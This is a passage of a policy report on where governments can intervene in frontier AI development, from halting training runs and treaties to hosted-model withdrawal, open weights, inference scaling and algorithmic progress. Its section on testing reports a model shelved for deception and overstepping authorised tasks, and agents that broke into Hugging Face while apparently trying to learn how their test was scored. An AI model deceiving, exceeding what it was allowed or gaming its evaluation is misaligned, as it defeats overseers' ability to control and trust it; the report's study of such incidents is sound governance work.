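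This favours responding in stages. The developer would pause briefly at once, then for longer if its staff cannot explain the warning, and a government would issue an order only after an outside review. OpenAI's 30-minute rule provides the first step. But the developer runs the detectors and decides whether an alarm is false, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

Mistakes are far more dangerous when rival states, rather than companies, decide whether to stop a training run. A government that bombs the wrong data centre cannot undo the attack, whereas a company can recover from an unnecessary pause. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open how to respond to a violation.

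### When a halt ends

OpenAI lifted its August restrictions gradually, letting each type of work resume once it met new security requirements. Restrictions can be lifted this way when they address a specific problem. A treaty against superintelligence has a much broader purpose, and its members may never agree that they have achieved it.

Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None stated the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly provided for members leaving early. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

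Any condition for resuming training has weaknesses. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and it lets developers prepare to restart the moment it arrives. Requiring experts to agree that further development is safe is closer to the purpose of a halt, but governments may disagree about which experts to trust. A period without AI accidents would show little about the more powerful models that the halt had prevented. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty named, even if the danger remained.

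Finke recommends an initial compute limit lasting five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for gradually raising the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke chose this notice period so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

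Scher and colleagues put more weight on preventing a member from breaking away. Their agreement has no end date, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters. Other countries could still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. If members disagree about whether the danger has passed, this agreement favours continuing the halt, whereas Finke's treaty eventually favours members who want to resume training.

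## Training compared with research, release and use

Training is easier to observe or stop than research or the use of models whose weights are public, which is another argument for intervening during training. The advantage is much smaller when compared with a model that only its developer runs. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models within a day. No American law at the time gave officials express power to halt a training run.

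The table shows how well each stage meets the four conditions of an intervention point. The ratings are judgements and apply to a national government dealing with a developer on its own territory at the end of 2026. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so customers receive only its outputs.

| Stage | Knowledge | Means | Authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
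| Research and experiments | Low | Low | Low | High if researchers obey |
| Final training run | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Testing and internal use | Low | High | Low | High |
| Release of a hosted model | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Publication of weights | Low before, high after | High before, almost none after | Disputed | High before, almost none after |
| Use of a hosted model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
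| Use of published weights | Low | Low | Low | Low |

An operator can halt the final training run immediately by stopping the chips. However, outsiders struggle to tell what a cluster is doing, and officials have no express power to order a halt. Even after a halt, someone with a copied checkpoint can resume training elsewhere, and a rival's model can provide similar capabilities.

### Research and experiments

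A ban on large training runs would achieve less each year if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher was the lead author of the draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the paper uses that treaty as its framework.

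Single experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the standard run's price and utilisation, that much compute would cost about $1,600 and take eight H100s four days. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, and his own treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

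Larger experiments are easier to notice. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in big ones, and some of the most important methods produce different gains at different scales, so anyone who wants to improve frontier models eventually needs a lot of chips. Leading developers run these tests in large data centres, where experiments and other research use most of the research and development compute. But a government that can identify the data centre still cannot tell which idea a given job is testing.

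People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could plausibly advance the frontier. He lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, auditors stationed inside companies, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only possible violations. Some of these have encouraging precedents. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others have weaker precedents. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections of any site, but none ever has. Monitoring people will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because software is easy to copy and hard to find.

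If researchers obeyed a ban, it could have a more lasting effect than halting a training run, because halting a run leaves the developer's methods intact. Scher estimates that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing results would face the courts' strong presumption against censorship before publication.

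One of Scher's most useful measures relies on the visibility of large training runs. Inspectors would review the code of every run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret group that had discovered a better method on a few chips would want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could recognise it. The measure fails if the group has its own large, unmonitored cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

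### Testing and internal use

Before release, a developer normally holds every copy of the finished model and can test what it does. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported faults included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, and no one could have inferred either from the size of the training run.

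OpenAI could make that decision because it had the test results. An outsider would first have to learn that the model existed, and developers can keep models private for months. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) warns that a company could greatly improve its best models without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's AI Act requires oversight only once a model is on the European market. The duty to notify the Commission begins earlier, so this somewhat understates the law. *Beyond Training* also cites a legal analysis which finds that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that regulators have yet to work out what the resulting duties mean in practice.

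Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A rule that takes effect only at release cannot prevent such incidents, and a limit on training compute would not necessarily have prevented this one. Rules on how developers isolate and monitor models during tests would address the problem more directly, and could also apply during reinforcement learning.

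### Withdrawing a hosted model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

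The speed of the withdrawal shows how effective intervention can be at this stage. Anthropic alone could end access for all its customers worldwide because none of them had a copy of the weights.

More was known about the danger than is usually known during training, though it was still disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws that were already known. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. If so, withdrawing these two models had little effect on security, just as halting one developer's training run achieves little when a rival has an equivalent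 model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could test its claim because the other models were public.

According to Anthropic, the order applied only to foreign nationals, so American employees could have kept using the models inside the company. Withdrawing a product from customers does not by itself remove any danger from internal use.

Officials have also acted just before a general release. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. The company did so under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration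 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name.

The government's legal authority is less clear than its practical power. The June order treated access to a hosted model as an export. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the administration's AI policy as part of a style of government that depends on broad executive discretion. In October, it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It says the standard applied in June would halt essentially all new releases if officials used it across the industry.

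The same power might also apply to models still in training. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could bar a developer's foreign staff from working on an unreleased model. That would slow the project even if the chips kept running.

### Why published weights are different

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Anyone who downloads them can run a complete copy without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. If a government later orders the developer to delete the original, the downloaded copies will still work.

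Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points. The supply of chips is one candidate, because running a very large model for many users takes a lot of them. But chip controls do little to stop someone who needs the model for only a few tasks.

The last good opportunity to intervene therefore comes before the developer publishes the weights, and outsiders may get little notice. A developer can publish soon after it finishes the model, whereas training usually takes weeks or months, and this longer window is one of the clearest advantages of acting during training. A halted run may leave a capable checkpoint behind, but the developer still controls who has it.

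American constitutional law may add to training's advantage as a point of intervention. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is still unclear whether model weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections whether or not they do. Courts might accept an order to stop running a cluster more readily than an order not to publish a file, because it looks less like a restriction on speech.

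### When capability comes from inference

Training is a good place to intervene partly because it determines most of what a model can do. That has become less true since developers learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the consequences in his February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He offers this rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

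effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference compute than usual should perform roughly as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

By the same rule, the smaller model would match a model from the standard run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used about 7,000 times the usual inference compute. Training it would cost about $1.6 million instead of $802 million. If it had 100 billion parameters and normally gave 1,000-token answers, each answer at this level of inference would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, that is about four H100-hours, or $8.

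At that price, a few excellent answers are cheap, and no cloud company would notice a job that small. But a service giving a million such answers a day would need about 164,000 H100s running constantly, more than the standard run uses. Heavy reliance on inference therefore makes misuse on a few tasks harder to prevent and large-scale use easier to see.

The rule probably overstates how far a small model can go. In a later report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord says that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. But the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and going further takes substantial research. Extra inference also helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

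### Who pays for the extra compute

Ord's essay also compares the total compute a model uses in training and in deployment:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of answers the model gives and I is the number of tokens in each answer. For a model of GPT-4's level, Ord uses 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these values, deployment uses more compute than pre-training after 10 billion answers. The formula leaves out constant factors. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so the crossover is closer to 30 billion answers.

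Ord believes that popular commercial models usually pass this point. That is compatible with the finding that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, because the rest also covered experiments and unreleased models.

Extra inference at deployment would change the comparison between stages. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the chips available on release day can do only 1% as many tasks. A new model would then spread more slowly, and governments would have longer to react after release. Anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an open-weight model would still have to pay for the inference. Inference can also run in many separate data centres, so outsiders watching the largest sites would learn less about who has the most capable systems.

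Ord's conclusions about compute thresholds became more moderate between the two publications. In the essay, Ord expected inference at deployment to derail regulation based on training compute. The report, published eight months later, says the thresholds need adjusting but not necessarily abandoning, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute, and these models also benefit from extra inference. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already tells developers to account for inference when they assess risk.

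### Inference inside the training run

Developers can also use the extra inference during training. A model produces better answers when it uses more computation, and the developer can train the next model to give those answers without the extra computation. Ord calls these two steps amplification and distillation, and a developer can repeat them many times. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go this way. The system played against itself using a search through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained its network to predict the results of the search.

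After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search it was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, which means the network's weights had come to hold much of the skill. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but he notes that the process could soon level off and that, when he wrote, no developer had shown it working on a large scale.

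This use of inference strengthens the case for acting at the training stage in one respect, because the computation takes place under the developer's control and counts as training compute under EU law. But it also means that a company's best model may be one that nobody outside the company has seen. Ord therefore recommends that developers disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

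### Controls on use

Companies that host models have many ways to monitor and restrict their customers. *Beyond Training* examines twenty controls on inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. For example, providers record the number of tokens in each request, identify the account behind it, filter harmful outputs and limit how fast a customer can send requests. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest paid tier and 4,000 in a much higher one. Some providers can also suspend a running deployment.

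The ratings measure whether the technology exists, which is a lower standard than being reliable enough for a regulator to use. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty controls and gave five of them the same rating. More importantly, the controls depend on the host being honest. None of them is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

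Monitoring use also intrudes more on ordinary people than monitoring training does. A cloud company checks a training run by investigating one large customer, but it may have to read private conversations to check how people use a model. This is a reason to prefer training as a point of control even where monitoring use would be technically easier.

### Capabilities added after training

Customers can make a model more capable in ways its developer did not foresee. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains". They include gains from extra inference, from the system around the model (such as software tools or teams of agents), and from restricted assets (such as classified data).

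Goemans and colleagues give several examples. A new way of combining repeated attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools for reading and testing code, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. In each case, the important change came after the base model was trained, so nobody could have observed it in the training run.

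The paper considers the objection that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve, and accepts that many of the best demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. It replies that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still need a frontier model. This argument supports rules on use where the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability rather than from being ahead of everyone else.

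Goemans and colleagues want governments to keep regulating models and also to regulate the companies that develop them, the systems built on them, autonomous agents and cloud services. A cloud company could check a customer's identity, signs of dangerous content and unusual patterns of computing, and investigate only when several of these raised concern. They doubt that misuse would always take enough inference to stand out, and they question whether such monitoring would be legal and affordable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators moved some responsibility to its customers, although they propose adding rules, not reducing developers' duties.

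Large pre-training runs gave regulators advantages that these alternatives would have to replace. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could see who was gathering the necessary chips and energy, predict roughly how much better the next model would be, and concentrate on a few rich companies. If progress depends more on other methods, he expects more developers to matter and more laws to miss their target or burden the wrong people. He suggests monitoring data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as pre-training.

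### Where training has the advantage

The best stage for intervention depends on the danger. Training is the best stage to intervene against a foreign government that builds a dangerous model for its own use. Such a government does not need to release the model, has no outside provider that could cut off its access, and can hide experiments much more easily than a cluster of 100,000 chips. Intervening during training is also better than waiting until release when a developer intends to publish the weights or thieves might steal them, since nobody can recall weights once they are published or stolen.

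Release and use are usually better points than training to intervene against misuse of a hosted model. Officials can act on what the finished model does, restrict only certain customers or functions, and reverse the restriction within days if they were wrong. Halting the training run would have required them to judge the danger much earlier, on weaker evidence, and would have denied the model to every legitimate user.

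Testing is the strongest alternative to training as a point for intervention. The developer still controls the model, and the evidence is much better than it was during the training run. Outsiders lack a reliable way to learn about the model and a legal right to act. They lack much the same things during training, so one law could cover both stages, as the FRONTIER Act would.

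## Whether frontier models will keep needing such large runs

A law on training can work only while dangerous models need training runs large enough for officials to find. Whether they will keep needing such runs depends on both the cost of training the newest frontier model, which rises each year because developers keep using more compute, and the cost of matching an existing model, which falls each year because chips and methods improve.

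The first cost has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If that continued, a frontier run three years after the $802 million standard run would cost $6.4 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much training compute by 2030 if recent growth continued.

Frontier training runs are not guaranteed to keep growing. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A frontier model does not always need a record-sized run, as the Claude models of 2026 also suggest.

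### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers express it as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If that factor is three, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁵ a year from now. Most estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress.

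One way to measure the factor is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The results for different levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, because each line was fitted to only a few models. The median was 16-fold and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change.

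Another way is to model how capability depends on compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differed in size but shared the same methods and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, ln F must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, a year, so the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year. The result is sensitive to k. The values of k from the first two Llama generations give falls of about fivefold and fourfold, but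 the value from the third gives 20-fold.

Anson Ho, who led that study, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower figure for progress with the data and model size held fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
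| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Not given | Fixed data and model size |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models |

Two other estimates are closer to the smaller figures in the table. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the price of running open models to estimate progress of about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

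The estimates differ partly because Scher's includes gains from training on a stronger model's outputs, which help developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. Tests can also exaggerate progress if developers tune newer models to do well on them. Ho finds his own figure hard to explain because tenfold progress a year would mean a roughly millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data account for much of the gain.

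Some algorithmic progress may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at larger scales, developers with small clusters would benefit less from new methods, and a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

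### The falling price of the standard run's capability

Suppose algorithmic progress is threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold, which means it doubles every 2.2 years. The price of matching the model from the standard run after t years is then:

cost = $802 million ÷ (3 × 1.37)ᵗ

This gives about $195 million after one year, $47 million after two and $12 million after three. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Its last column shows when the necessary run would fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

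| Algorithmic progress per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | $366 million | $167 million | $76 million | 41 months |
| 3-fold | $195 million | $47 million | $12 million | 18 months |
| 6-fold | $98 million | $12 million | $1.4 million | 11 months |
| 10-fold | $59 million | $4.3 million | $0.3 million | 8 months |

The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, that the follower knows the new methods, and that it achieves the same utilisation as the original developer. It also assumes that rental prices fall as fast as chips improve, which a shortage could prevent. The figures cover only the final run. If the $12 million run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the follower's total research compute would cost $50 million to $120 million, though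 it could avoid some of that cost by copying.

The actual cost of training a model to a given capability can fall much faster. Grok 4 used about as much compute as the standard run and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. At the standard price and utilisation, that much compute costs about $9 million.

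GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. This comparison probably overstates normal progress. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was inefficient for its size. Still, the example shows that an expensive run does not guarantee a long lead.

As the compute requirement falls, training runs become harder for outsiders to detect. If the requirement falls to a third each year, a developer could match the standard run's model after three years with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 3,700 H100s could do that in 167 days, using less than 6 megawatts. Epoch AI uses its satellite tracker to look for American sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more.

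Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments that want to limit training would have to keep lowering the compute threshold and eventually monitor much smaller clusters. He expects limits on compute to become unworkable if progress continues long enough, for example if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Why large developers usually get there first

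Better methods help leading developers as well as their followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can achieve more with the compute it already has. The company with the most compute can therefore use the same improvements to move further ahead, and will usually discover a new capability before others can afford it.

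Ho and colleagues' formula shows how large the lead might be. If two developers use the same methods, b is the same for both, and the gap between their models depends only on k and the ratio of their compute. A developer with ten times as much compute leads by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. Frontier models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the follower is about eight months behind. If the follower's compute stayed constant while methods improved, it would need about 16 months to reach the leader's present level.

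A follower could close the gap sooner if it found better methods than the leader. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho doubts that this will happen often. Scarce compute encourages researchers to be efficient, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research which found that the largest past advances also needed a great deal of compute to develop and test.

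Copying the leader's methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learns a new method still has to do its own training run while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

If the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the leaders' advantage offers little protection unless their better models also improve the defences.

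### Learning from a leader's outputs

A follower can save more compute by training on answers from the leader's model. Ho estimates that this cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The method needs little data. Developers used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude.

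A model's size limits how much it can learn from a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The leading developer can also keep its best model private, leaving others no outputs to train on. Training on another model's outputs is therefore least useful to a developer trying to reach a capability that nobody has released.

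### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models matter most here because once someone publishes one, others can use its capabilities without paying for any training. The best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in general capability in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and about four months behind in the first part of 2026.

The lag is longer for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*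 compares these gaps with one of six to ten months for most of 2025.

An average lag can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

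These lags measure the time between public releases, so they understate the time since the leader trained its model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a model, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. If a leader holds a model back for three months and an open-weight equivalent appears seven months after that model's release, the equivalent comes out ten months after the leader finished training.

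Some countries may soon be able to train useful models of their own. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Buying and powering enough H100 chips would cost $8 million to $14 million, compared with $19 million to $32 million for older A100s.

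The lower range is optimistic because it assumes that the chips achieve 55% of their peak 8-bit rate, whereas the figures DeepSeek reported imply about 17%. The estimate also leaves out staff and research costs. At DeepSeek's rate, the H100 option would cost about $27 million to $45 million, still below the $52 million limit that Malagon and colleagues set for a national project. They expect the model to be good enough for education, public administration and local languages, but not to be a frontier model. The example therefore shows that many governments can afford to train a capable model, but not that they can afford to compete with the leading developers.

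### Training across several sites

A frontier run can be split across several sites. Google had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres by 2023. When a company links its own large sites, each one remains visible, and inspectors can add up the compute if they know which sites worked together. A run spread over many smaller sites is harder to rule out. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that rules aimed only at large clusters could miss such runs, and recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

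### How much time control over the first run buys

Controlling a single company's run would gain governments little time. In late 2025, the ten most capable models came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about four months of frontier progress. If governments controlled the runs of all the leading developers, the evidence on open-weight models suggests that others would take roughly six months to a year to catch up. It could take longer if the leaders never released their models, because followers could not train on the models' outputs and might not know that the capabilities were possible. It could take less time if followers already had similar methods and enough chips.

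The value of that time depends on whether officials stop the first run or let it finish under supervision. AISI describes open-weight models' lag in cyber capability as time for defenders to prepare while they have access to the best closed models. Defenders could use a newly trained model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight equivalent appears. Stopping the run would give them more time but leave them without that model.

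Much of this work is ordinary software maintenance. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. A company could use the months before such a model becomes widely available to deliver its fixes faster.

Supervision is a poor choice if the model is dangerous even in its developer's hands. Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of such models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted. He also thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would need limits on research.

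Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, wants governments to prepare before they decide whether to call a halt. He recommends that they track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. Some of this could start within months, but new security features in chips could take about six to eight years to develop and deploy widely, so governments need to begin before the first dangerous run.
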